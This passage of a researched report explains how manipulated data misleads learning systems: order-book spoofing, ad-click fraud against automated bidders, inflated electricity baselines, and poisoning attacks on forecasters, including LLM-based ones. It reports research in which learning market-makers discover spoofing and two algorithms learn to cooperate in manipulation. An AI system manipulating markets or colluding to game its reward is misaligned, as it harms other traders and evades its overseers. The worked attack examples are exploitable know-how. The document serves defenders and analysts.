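size × e^(−βt) × e^(−ηδ),

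where t is the time since the order arrived and δ is its distance from the middle of the market. The network receives totals for several values of β and η, so it can learn how quickly an order's influence fades with time and distance. Distance turned out to be critical, and the researchers argue that a model without it cannot describe spoofing properly.

They then calculated, for each large order, whether a spoofer could have expected to profit from the price movement it would cause, and found that this was true of 31% of them. These orders were not necessarily false, because an honest order can move the price just as far. A learner on such an exchange would therefore discard a great deal of genuine information if it treated every order capable of misleading it as suspicious.

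### Algorithms that learn to spoof

The spoofers described so far have been people or programs written to spoof. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) shows that a market-making algorithm can learn to spoof without being told to. García Arenas's thesis develops the model further.

The algorithm earns money by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. At each step it knows how many units it holds, its inventory q, and which way the book tilts. The tilt depends on

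(volume at the best bid − volume at the best ask) ÷ (sum of the two volumes).

Order-book imbalance is the number of shares at the best bid minus the number at the best ask, divided by their sum. The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance exceeds 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. With 200 shares at the best bid and 800 at the best ask, the imbalance is −0.6, so the book is sell-heavy. An extra buy order for 1,500 shares at the best bid raises the imbalance to 0.36 and makes the book buy-heavy.

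The algorithm can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade at once at the best available price, or do nothing. Any unfilled order disappears before the next step. The reward at each step is

change in wealth − αq²,

where α measures how much the algorithm's owner dislikes holding inventory.

Each of these actions has an honest use on its own, but the algorithm manipulates the market by using them in a particular sequence. Suppose it holds two shares, its target is zero, and sell orders outweigh buy orders in the book. It places a large buy order, so that buy orders now outweigh sell orders. Other traders expect the price to rise and start buying. At the next step the algorithm places a sell order, which is now more likely to trade.

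Nasdaq data from April 2023 show how much the tilt matters. These are the chances that a limit order traded within one second:

| Share | Order | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Sell | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Apple | Buy | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Intel | Sell | 1.6% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Intel | Buy | 5.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Real trading algorithms respond to volume imbalance. García Arenas cites a survey in which Dutch trading firms told their regulator that it was among the most important of the hundreds of inputs their algorithms use.

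Cartea and colleagues prove that, for some values of α, the best strategy includes manipulation if these conditions hold:

- In a buy-heavy book, a sell order is more likely to trade than a buy order.
- In a sell-heavy book, a buy order is more likely to trade than a sell order.
- A large order makes the book more likely to tilt its way at the next step.

García Arenas's version adds a technical requirement that the highest chances on the two sides be similar. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy in this setting, whatever its learning method. Manipulation is more likely when α is low, because the large buy order may trade (a 22% chance for Apple in a sell-heavy book) and leave the algorithm with another share to sell. Manipulation disappears as the gap between bid and ask shrinks to zero, because a limit order then gets no better price than trading at once.

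The conditions on the chances of trading held for Apple, Amazon and Intel at every interval the researchers tested, from half a second to five seconds. García Arenas extends the analysis to Cisco, Microsoft and Tesla and finds that an algorithm would learn to manipulate all six shares for some range of α.

The data don't show that any algorithm has done so. They also describe books that mostly tilted because of genuine orders, and traders might respond less to a tilt created by one large order. Fabre and Challet also object that the model puts the large order at the best price, where real spoofers rarely place one because a big seller could fill all of it. García Arenas allows for accidental fills but assumes that at most one unit trades, which makes manipulation look safer than it would be. Given these limits, the result is mainly a reason to test market-making algorithms, because it identifies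 an incentive that real markets seem to provide.

Raising α is hard to rely on as a precaution against manipulation. García Arenas gives a level of α above which the algorithm will never manipulate. With the one-second figures for Apple, this level is more than five times the gap between bid and ask. As a rule of thumb, though, α must be several orders of magnitude smaller than the gap for the algorithm to make a market at all. Manipulation may well stop at a much lower α, but a firm would have to test its own algorithm to find that point.

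Two such algorithms can also learn to cooperate. In one test with Amazon data, both started with four units and learned while trading at half-second intervals. Over 50 intervals, one averaged about 15 manipulative sequences and the other about one. According to Cartea and colleagues, one algorithm lets the other benefit from its sequences so that their large orders don't cancel out. A defender who looks for one account placing orders on both sides of the book could miss this cooperation.

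An algorithm may also find ways to manipulate prices with real trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which a trade of v units moves the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1. A trade ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far, so ten equal purchases raise the price about eight times as far as one sale of the same total volume lowers it. A trader can profit by buying slowly and selling quickly, as long as the sale is small enough that it doesn't lower the price it receives too much.

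The researchers gave a reinforcement-learning agent no description of this rule. The agent had to start and finish with no holdings, so it could profit only by moving the price. When random price movements were moderate, it learned to manipulate the price profitably from limited data and did better than a method that was given the form of the rule and only had to estimate its parameters. When the movements were small, the other method did better, and when they were large, neither found a way to profit.

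## How fake clicks mislead automated ad bidding

An automated ad bidder values a click by how often similar clicks have led to a conversion. The advertiser sets a target, the average amount it is willing to pay for each conversion. In the simplest version of the method, the bidder then offers

bid per click = target × estimated chance that the click leads to a conversion.

Google's Smart Bidding is more complicated, but it also uses conversion rates to help calculate bids, according to Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021).

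Suppose an advertiser wants people to sign up for a free trial and sets a target of $50 per sign-up. On an honest website, 1,000 clicks bring 20 sign-ups, a rate of 2%, so the automated bidder offers $1.00 a click. On another website, 1,000 clicks bring only 5 sign-ups, so a click there is worth $0.25. But that site's owner runs software that fills in the sign-up form another 45 times under invented names. The bidder records 50 sign-ups, a rate of 5%, and offers $2.50 a click, which is ten times what the click is worth and more than it offers on the honest site.

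### How the error grows

Suppose the advertiser spends $2,000 a week and pays exactly what it bids. In week 1 the bidder has no data on either site and pays $1.00 a click on both. From week 2 it pays $2.50 on the fraudulent site and $1.00 on the honest one. The fraudulent site takes a growing share of the budget because its owner's software can produce clicks as fast as the bidder will buy them.

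| Week | Spent on fraudulent site | Spent on honest site | Conversions recorded | Real conversions | Recorded cost of each | True cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 70 | 25 | $29 | $80 |
| 2 | $1,500 | $500 | 40 | 13 | $50 | $154 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $0 | 40 | 4 | $50 | $500 |

The advertiser's reports show nothing wrong. In weeks 2 and 3 the recorded cost is exactly on target because the bidder sets its bids to meet that target. The advertiser would discover the problem only by checking how many sign-ups became paying customers.

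Fake conversions can also arrive sooner than real ones, because software can fill in a form within seconds of the click, while a real customer may need two days to decide. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that if most conversions come within two days of the click, the bidding system takes about two days to adjust.

The damage can spread beyond the fraudulent site, because bidders also learn from details such as device and location. If the fake sign-ups all seem to come from Windows computers in Dallas, the bidder may start paying more for Windows users in Dallas on every site, and blocking the fraudulent site would not correct that.

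### Who fakes clicks, and why

Publishers do it because they earn money when someone views or clicks an ad on their pages. They don't always need fake conversions. The Wall Street Journal described scammers whose bots (programs that imitate visitors) first browse news sites to build a browsing history that looks human. The bots then visit the scammers' own sites, where advertisers bid to show them ads because they look like promising shoppers. DoubleVerify (2025), a company that checks ads for fraud, quotes this passage in its reply to the article. These bots mislead the bidder about the visitor, whereas in the sign-up example it is misled about the website.

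A rival may use fake clicks to use up an advertiser's budget. Suppose a search ad gets 1,000 clicks and 20 conversions, so the automated bidder pays $1.00 a click. The rival's software then adds 1,000 clicks and no conversions. The advertiser pays for the extra clicks, and the apparent conversion rate falls from 2% to 1%, which cuts the next bid to $0.50. The rival can then win the same auctions more cheaply. A rival who mainly wants to spoil the model could instead fake sign-ups from searches that rarely produce customers, so that the bidder spends the advertiser's money on those searches.

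Sellers fake clicks to gain rank. In the earlier example of Bing's auction, the $3 bidder lost with a score of 0.06 against 0.10. If fake clicks raised that bidder's estimated chance of a click from 2% to 4%, its score would rise to 0.12, and it would win the space for $2.50 a click. Here the misled learner is the search engine. Later sections cover rankings that withstand fake users, as well as bidders who hold back to lower the minimum price in future auctions.

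An advertiser that counts sign-ups or form submissions as conversions is far more exposed to fake conversions than one that counts purchases, because purchases cost more to fake.

### Why a refund does not repair the model

According to Google's *Invalid clicks*, Google removes the invalid clicks it detects from an advertiser's reports and bills, and gives a credit, where possible, for those it finds after billing. Suppose it refunds the full $1,500 the advertiser spent on the fraudulent site in week 2. If the bidder still has a 5% conversion rate on record for that site, it will offer $2.50 a click again the next morning.

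Google's guidance on invalid clicks covers bills and reports, but not whether a late detection also corrects what the bidder has learned. Google says that in rare cases it removes an invalid click but keeps the conversion that followed, which it regards as valid. Doing this with a fake conversion would make the bidder's estimate worse. In the example, removing the 45 fake clicks but keeping their conversions would leave 50 conversions from 955 clicks and raise the bid from $2.50 to $2.62.

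Correcting the bidder's data takes a separate step, such as excluding the bad days with Google's data exclusion tool. Google's *About data exclusions* says an advertiser can limit an exclusion to particular campaigns or devices, but the tool can't limit one to particular websites. Excluding all of week 1 would therefore discard 25 real conversions along with the 45 fake ones. Google recommends the tool for outages and warns that frequent or prolonged use can harm bidding, so it is poorly suited to persistent fraud. A later section covers more precise ways to remove bad data from a bidder's history.

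A refund also can't recover lost sales. In week 3 the advertiser got 4 real conversions for money that would have bought 40 on the honest site, if enough clicks had been available there. Ad buyers told the Journal that they rarely seek refunds anyway, because the firms they pay to detect bots report finding so few bots. Jay Friedman, who runs the agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that even when those firms return their own fees, the advertiser has still lost the money it spent on ad space and data (*Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*).

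### Methbot and 3ve

In two US criminal cases, fraudsters used software to imitate an audience for ads. In one, Aleksandr Zhukov ran a supposed advertising network that other networks paid to place ads, mostly videos, on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages. His software misrepresented these pages to advertisers as belonging to more than 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times.

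The scheme, known as Methbot, used programs that imitated people by moving a fake mouse, stopping videos partway through, getting past tests meant to block bots and appearing to be logged in to Facebook. Zhukov also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of US internet providers to make the servers look like home and office computers.

Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016, and its victims paid more than $7 million, according to prosecutors. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* repeats a much larger estimate, that the scheme sold $3 million to $5 million of ads a day. At that rate, it would have passed the prosecutors' total within three days. The prosecutors' figure seems safer to use.

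From December 2015 to October 2018, the operators of the ad fraud scheme 3ve used malicious software to access more than 1.7 million of other people's computers. Browsers hidden from the owners loaded ads on fabricated pages. The computers already had genuine home and business IP addresses, so the operators had less to disguise. They also checked whether security companies had flagged a computer as fraudulent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*.

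Businesses paid more than $29 million for 3ve's fake views, and the government recovered about half of that money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* reports that two of the three operators pleaded guilty and were sentenced, while the third was still at large in May 2022.

The prosecutors counted payments but did not measure how the fake views affected automated bidders' estimates. Both schemes put real publishers' names on fake pages, which could easily have distorted those estimates. Suppose half of the ad views recorded under a newspaper's name come from bots that never buy anything. The newspaper's apparent conversion rate is then half its true rate, and a bidder that relies on that rate will offer half as much. The newspaper therefore loses revenue to lower bids as well as to the fraudster.

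### The dispute over openly declared bots

Some bots don't hide that they are bots. In March 2025 Adalytics, which sells ad-transparency services, published a study of ads served to three web crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically), none of which exists to commit fraud. HTTP Archive, which keeps records of web pages, identifies itself as a bot and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. URLScan.io, which checks pages for security threats, and the third crawler, which belongs to an unnamed company, usually look like ordinary browsers.

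The crawlers were bots, so every ad in their records was served to a bot. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reports that these included ads from thousands of brands over at least five years. Code in some of the ads suggested that the advertisers were paying for a service to avoid bots.

Adalytics also found that the publisher tool of one detection firm, Integral Ad Science, labelled 17% of the visits by declared bots as human, and 77% of those by undeclared bots. Adalytics stressed that it had not measured how common such ads are and could not tell which company was at fault in any given case.

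The firms disputed the findings. DoubleVerify replied that it had correctly identified the bots in every example it saw before publication and had removed those views from the counts that advertisers use for billing. It added that when its filter is switched on before bidding, self-declared bots receive less than 0.03% of ads bought through automated auctions. Integral Ad Science said it had flagged both crawlers that Adalytics named, and that outsiders cannot determine its final decision from the label they see. It also said its models require enough evidence before they confirm fraud, to avoid blocking real people. The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform in the study, told AdExchanger only that it would keep reviewing its partners' performance.

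The Media Rating Council, an industry body that audits detection firms, partly defended them. It pointed out that firms such as DoubleVerify and HUMAN Security only advise on which visitors are bots, and that the buying and selling platforms decide whether to serve an ad. AdExchanger's anonymous sources were more critical. One bot-detection expert called the results "a detection failure", because a system that misses a bot on the first day should recognize the same bot three years later.

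In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland let most of DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics proceed, including claims of defamation and false advertising, according to *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). The court found it plausible that Adalytics's study had misled readers into thinking DoubleVerify's customers paid for views by bots. The ruling decided only whether the claims could go forward, not who is right about the bots.

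Most of this dispute is about billing. Both sides accept that some ads reached bots, and the detection firms' main defence is that they remove these views afterwards. The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) gives a good reason for waiting: blocking a bot at once helps its operator work out how it was detected. But a bidder that updates every two days may learn from the views before anyone removes them. Its owner should therefore check that later corrections reach the training data, not only the invoice. The Council also thinks it very likely that a material amount of the more sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected, so some fake views will probably never be corrected.

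### How much traffic is invalid

Recent figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against invalid traffic. Lunio, one such company, studied 414 million clicks on retail brands' ads between October 2025 and June 2026, and classed 5% of them as invalid. Its definition includes accidental clicks and clicks by competitors as well as bots. PPC Land (2026) reports these rates for ads on Google:

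| Type of campaign | October–December 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search with AI Max | 2.46% | 5.28% |
| Search without AI Max | 3.72% | 3.07% |
| Shopping | 4.16% | 7.51% |

AI Max is a set of Google features, one of which lets software choose more of the searches on which an ad appears. Lunio's headline figure, 72% more invalid traffic for campaigns using AI Max, matches only the last quarter in the table. In the first quarter shown, those campaigns had the lower rate. The rise is still worth investigating, though the advertisers who turned the features on may have differed from those who did not.

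DoubleVerify reported the opposite trend: among campaigns that use protection, its rates of fraud and invalid traffic fell in a year by 41% in North America and 45% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. PPC Land notes that both companies could be right, because Lunio has described its samples as campaigns it monitors without blocking anything. Each company's result also helps sell its own product.

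Even an accurate invalid-click rate is a poor measure of the harm to a bidder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clicks are invalid and the other 950 convert at 2%, giving 19 sales. With a target of $50 per conversion, the bid would be $1.00 per click without the invalid clicks. If the invalid clicks never convert, the estimated conversion rate falls to 1.9% and the bid to $0.95. If each one comes with a fake conversion, the estimate rises to 6.9% and the bid to $3.45. The number of fake conversions matters far more here than the share of invalid clicks, so an advertiser should find out how many of its conversions are fake.

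### Shopping agents and other honest bots

AI systems that browse and shop for people are hard to classify as valid or invalid traffic. Integral Ad Science counts even legitimate bots used by search engines and large language models as invalid. This makes sense for a crawler that only copies pages, because it will never buy anything. But an agent that someone sends to find running shoes may click an ad and place an order. Google defines an invalid click as one without genuine interest in the business and lists clicks from automated tools as an example, yet this agent's automated click comes from a person's genuine interest in buying shoes.

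The choice of label changes the bids. Suppose 1,000 clicks by people lead to 20 sales, and 200 clicks by agents lead to 10. The target is still $50.

| What the bidder learns from | Estimated rate | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| All clicks and sales | 2.5% | $1.25 |
| People's clicks and sales only | 2.0% | $1.00 |
| People's clicks, but all sales | 3.0% | $1.50 |

The first bid is right on average, but too high for people and too low for agents, whose clicks are worth $2.50. The second bid leaves out a third of the sales. The third bid is too high overall, and could result from a filter that deletes an agent's click but keeps its purchase.

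Agents could also lower the bids without anyone intending it. If the 200 clicks came from agents that compared prices and bought nothing, a bidder that learned from every click would calculate a purchase rate of 1.7% and bid $0.83, even though people were as likely to buy as before.

Nobody seems to have a good measure of this traffic yet. DoubleVerify, which sells ad protection, reported that in some studies of unprotected ads, AI bots produced up to ten times as many clicks as people. That figure does not separate shopping agents from crawlers.

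A separate estimate for shopping agents would improve bids if the bidder can recognize the agents. Some agents will look like ordinary browsers, and a fraudster could make bots claim to be shopping agents. An advertiser can avoid part of the problem by counting only purchases that customers have paid for and kept. These sales are expensive to fake, and they are worth the same to the business whether a person or an agent clicked the ad.

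## How manipulated demand data misleads forecasts, prices and payments

Grid operators pay some large customers to use less electricity when supply is tight, an arrangement called demand response. Nobody can measure the electricity that a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator forecasts it. This forecast, the baseline, is usually an average of the customer's recent use, and

payment = price × (baseline − metered use).

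The customer can therefore earn money by cutting its use on the days when the operator pays, or by raising it on the days that set the baseline.

### Inflating past use

Suppose a site normally uses 1.0 MW for ten hours a day. It runs at 1.5 MW on the five days that set its baseline, then returns to 1.0 MW, and the operator pays it for a 0.5 MW cut that never happened. If electricity costs $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the operator pays the same price for cuts, the extra electricity costs the site $2,000. It then collects $400 a day, so it breaks even after five paid days and has made a profit of $38,000 after 100.

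A forecast that kept updating would correct itself within days, but the operator has a good reason to leave out the days on which it pays for a cut. If it included them, an honest customer that cut its use every day would soon have a lower baseline and earn nothing. This exclusion lets a customer prevent the correction by offering a "cut" every day, because the operator then gets no new data on the customer's normal use. Similarly, the ad bidder gets no new data on a website it has rejected, because it never retries it.

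### The New England paper mills

Two paper mills in Maine joined a programme of this kind in July 2007. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, set each customer's baseline from its electricity use over the first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. A customer could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely if the operator accepted its offer every day, according to *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets. Customers could easily get their offers accepted by bidding the minimum of $50 per MWh, because the market price was nearly always higher.

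One of the mills, Rumford Paper, used about 95 MW and generated most of it on site. A consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, suggested turning the generator down during the five days when the operator measured the baseline. On those days, the mill's purchases from the grid rose to 30 to 45 MW shortly before 7 a.m., then fell to 5 to 10 MW at 6 p.m. The mill's machines could run as usual, since only the source of the electricity changed.

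The consultancy's managing member, Richard Silkman, told the mill that it could earn back the cost of the extra purchases, about $120,000, within a week. The operator paid $36,193 for the first day, so four such days would have been enough. FERC found that in the following months the mill never cut its use or raised its own generation beyond its normal routine, and the consultancy acknowledged that it had not expected any reduction.

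Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes how the mill turned its generator down by 3 MW during the measured hours, at a cost of about $10,000. Over the next six months, the operator paid $445,901 for the mill's supposed cuts. The mill received $379,016, about 38 times what it had spent, and the intermediary that had enrolled it kept the rest.

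Competitive Energy Services told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that it had broken no rules and that the programme was later found to have a design flaw. The formula was easy to exploit, but the programme's manual required customers to be willing and able to interrupt their electricity use. In February 2008 the operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121, and Lincoln's offers stopped being accepted. A later section covers more thorough redesigns of the baseline.

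### Stadium lights and vented gas

A baseline that uses very recent data is cheaper to inflate. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern US, let the firm Enerwise measure its customers' cuts in electricity use against their use in the hours around an emergency. One Enerwise customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which runs the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. On 24 September 2010, PJM announced an emergency that would start in two hours. Witnesses then saw the stadium's lights come on, although the Orioles had no home game that day.

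Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Before a 2009 test, they switched on lights and ventilation, then switched them off 15 minutes before it began. The lights earned nobody extra money, because Enerwise had exceeded its overall commitment in the test by more than the lights added, and PJM used a different baseline for the 2010 emergencies. Without admitting or denying a violation, Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and to return $20,726 it had earned by promising cuts from backup generators that could not reliably run together.

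The largest of these cases involved a much longer cycle. Linde's plant in northwest Indiana separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon, and can draw up to 330 MW. The Midwestern grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline from certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days when MISO had accepted the plant's offer to cut its use. Linde calculated that a week of high use would set its baseline for the next 38 days. Between December 2019 and February 2022, the plant averaged 6.5 days of high use followed by 41 days of lower use, and MISO paid Linde for the lower use.

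At first Linde mainly scheduled the plant's production around the formula. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) reports that from 2020 Linde also ran some equipment solely to raise the baseline and released the resulting gases into the air. Scheduling is harder to police than waste, because a factory may have an honest reason to produce more one week and less the next. FERC's enforcement staff therefore relied on the simpler point that Linde did not reduce its electricity use below the level it had already planned when MISO accepted an offer.

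### What the schemes earned and what the penalties cost

| Party | Amount received | Penalty set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $2.84 million | $10 million | FERC accepted $3.04 million in all because of the mill's bankruptcy |
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Settled in 2020 for a $708,159 penalty and return of the money |
| Lincoln Paper | $379,016 | $5 million | The mill was bankrupt and unlikely to pay in full |
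| Linde | $48.5 million | $10.5 million | Agreed to return the money and pay the penalty |

FERC's list of enforcement cases also records a $600,000 penalty for Silkman in the 2020 settlement. The Rumford figure, from Troutman Energy Report, is only $200,000 more than the mill had received. Linde's utility, which had passed Linde's offers to MISO, agreed to return another $7.7 million. Linde and the utility accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied a violation.

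These penalties may not deter a similar scheme. Suppose a company can gain $48.5 million and, if caught, must return it and pay another $10.5 million. Ignoring other costs, the scheme is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above 82%. Linde participated for five years.

A customer can even profit without inflating anything. Suppose a factory's use varies at random between 0.8 and 1.2 MW around a baseline of 1.0 MW. If the operator pays for days below the baseline and deducts nothing for days above it, the factory earns money from ordinary variation. MISO paid Big River Steel, an Arkansas mill, when its use fell below its baseline during normal operations. In 2023 the mill agreed to pay a $6 million penalty, and the mill and its utility agreed to return $21 million, according to FERC.

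In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. It found that they had collected payments for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce electricity use. As with baseline inflation, the operators were paying for the difference between actual use and use that nobody could observe, though this case did not involve an inflated baseline. American Efficient denies wrongdoing, according to E&E News' *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*.

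The payments in these cases are well documented, but the effect on grid operation is less clear. The intermediary for the two paper mills warned in January 2008 that inflated baselines might reflect normal use rather than cuts the operator could depend on. An operator that counted on 20 MW of imaginary cuts during a heatwave would have to find another 20 MW at short notice. None of these orders describes a resulting power shortage.

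### Faking a shortage

Ride-hailing apps raise fares when too few drivers are available, which gives drivers a reason to make themselves look scarce. Suppose ten drivers are waiting at an airport and eight passengers are about to land. A trip pays $20, so each driver earns $16 on average. If five drivers log off just before the passengers open the app, the app counts five drivers for eight passengers and adds $10 to each fare. The five drivers then log back on.

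If all eight passengers accept the higher fare, each driver's expected earnings rise to $24. If two give up, expected earnings are $18, still more than $16, but if three give up, earnings fall to $15 and the trick fails. One driver acting alone would gain nothing, because nine drivers are still enough for eight passengers.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Supply Shortages from Dynamic Pricing in On-Demand Mobility*, used game theory to work out when a pricing rule rewards this kind of collective action. They also examined ride-hailing prices at 137 locations around the world, separated brief price spikes from slower changes in demand, and found patterns consistent with artificial shortages.

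The platform cannot tell from price data alone whether a particular spike came from drivers logging off together or from several flights landing at once. It can check whether the same drivers repeatedly log off together and return a few minutes later. The effect on its forecasts is conjecture, but a model trained on the spikes may predict a shortage whenever those flights land, leading the platform to raise fares or send more drivers there in advance.

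### Holding stock without paying

Bots can create a similar shortage by reserving airline seats or putting goods in online baskets, then letting the reservations expire. OWASP, a software security non-profit, calls this denial of inventory.

The effect of fake reservations on a forecaster depends on what the forecaster counts. Suppose a flight has 100 seats left and customers would buy 60 of them at $150. Bots hold 70 seats until departure, renewing each reservation as it expires, so customers can buy only 30.

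- If the pricing program counts reservations as sales, it sees a flight that is filling quickly and may raise the fare to $250. Some customers then buy from a rival.
- If the program counts only payments, it records 30 sales at most. Next year's forecast then starts at half of the true demand.

An attacker who holds seats without buying them can make today's price too high and next year's forecast too low. An airline can reduce the forecast error by recording how many seats were actually available each hour, so that its forecasting model does not treat blocked sales as a lack of interest. OWASP's definition of the attack covers holding stock, which is easy to observe, but nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much this changes an airline's fares or forecasts.

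### Steering a forecaster through its data

An attacker who can change the numbers a forecaster reads does not need to alter real demand at all. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), studied forecasters that predict the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent values. The simplest version uses only the latest value. For example:

next hour's demand = 20 + 0.8 × this hour's demand.

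If demand is steady at 100 MW, the forecast for every future hour is also 100 MW. Suppose an attacker then changes the latest reading to 110 MW while true demand stays at 100 MW.

| Hours ahead | Forecast before the attack | Forecast after it | Error after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 108.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 106.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 100 | 105.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 101.1 | 1.1 |

The error after h hours is 0.8^h times the change in the reading. After three hours this factor is 0.8^3 = 0.512, so an attacker who wants to raise the three-hour forecast by 10 MW must raise the reading by 10 ÷ 0.512, or about 19.5 MW.

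If the forecaster uses more lags, the attacker can spread the change across several readings. Suppose the forecaster gives the latest reading a weight of 0.5 and the one before it a weight of 0.3. An attacker who alters only the latest reading must raise it by 16 MW to raise the next forecast by 8 MW. Raising the latest reading by 11.8 MW and the one before it by 7.1 MW has the same effect, and neither change stands out as much.

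Alfeld and colleagues turned this into a general method. The attacker specifies the forecasts it wants and the limits on what it can change, and the method calculates the best attack. These attacks worked better than random changes or a simple greedy strategy on synthetic and real data. Although the paper's title uses the term "data poisoning", this is a decision-time attack unless the forecaster later retrains on the false readings.

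Companies can also distort forecasts by changing when real transactions occur, sometimes legally. Suppose a company would earn $10 million in each of four quarters but shifts sales and costs between them to report $7 million, $9 million, $11 million and $13 million. The annual total is still $40 million, but an investor's model that extends the trend predicts $15 million for the next quarter.

*Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) considers an attacker who pushes the measured quantity itself. The attacker chooses each push to keep the forecasts close to a desired path with as little pushing as possible. In the one-lag example, if real demand follows the same equation as the forecaster, raising demand from 100 to 110 MW takes a push of 10 MW. Holding it there takes a push of only 2 MW each hour, because most of the earlier increase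 carries over. Chen and Zhu also tested an attacker who had to estimate the model from data, and they report that the attacks were effective.

### Load forecasters and pretrained models

Electricity forecasts are easier to attack through their temperature data, because many forecasters get it from online weather services. Suppose a forecasting model adds 300 MW of demand for air conditioning for each degree above 25°C. If an attacker changes tomorrow's predicted temperature from 33°C to 31°C, the demand forecast falls by 600 MW. The operator may not notice, because weather forecasts are often wrong by a degree or two.

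Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) simulated attacks of this kind in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. By altering only the temperature data, they could push forecasts up or down without knowing how the forecasting model worked. They linked the errors to higher generating costs and to load shedding, in which an operator cuts off some customers to protect the grid.

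More recent forecasting models use large neural networks pretrained on many different time series, or LLMs that process the numbers as text. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked several of them, including TimeGPT and a method that uses GPT-4, with access only to the models' outputs. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input harmed the forecasts much more than random noise of the same size. Models that also use news have a further weakness, which the next section covers.

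Changes chosen by an attacker move a forecast more than random noise of the same size because random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a forecaster averages 100 readings. An attacker who raises every reading by 10 MW raises the forecast by 10 MW. Random noise that moves each reading up or down by 10 MW typically moves the forecast by only about 1 MW. An engineer who tests this forecaster with random noise could therefore underestimate the effect of an attack by a factor of about ten.

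The tests on pretrained models also assume that the attacker has a great deal of access to the data. A shopper can change a few entries in a store's sales history, but usually not the whole series. The results matter most for forecasters that buy their data from one supplier or read it from a public feed.

### What the attacker must control and who could notice

| Method | What the attacker must control | Who could notice |
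|---|---|---|
| Inflating past use | Its own use on the days that set the baseline | The grid operator, from hourly meter data |
| Logging off together | Enough of the drivers in one place | The platform, from log-in records |
| Holding stock | Enough accounts or internet addresses to avoid a limit | The seller, by comparing reservations with payments |
| Altering the data | A data feed or stored records | Anyone with an independent copy of the data |

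Secure meters and signed data feeds help only against the last method. Rumford's meter was accurate on all five baseline days, and the drivers who log off really are unavailable for a few minutes. Taking the median daily reading, a defence covered later, would not have helped in Rumford's case either, because the mill inflated all five readings.

The better check is to compare the learner's data with data the attacker had less reason to change. For Rumford, that could have been its grid purchases in the months before it joined, or its purchases just before 7 a.m. and just after 6 p.m. For a weather feed, it could be a second supplier's data. A mismatch doesn't prove intent, since a generator can happen to break down in the week when the baseline is measured. But a grid operator can measure the baseline again before it pays, even without proof of intent.

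## How false news and commentary mislead language-model agents

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to post a false report of two explosions at the White House. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost $136.5 billion in value within three minutes, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes, and share prices soon recovered.

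On 7 April 2025, a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs caused a much larger swing. The headline attributed the claim to his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. The S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the story, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

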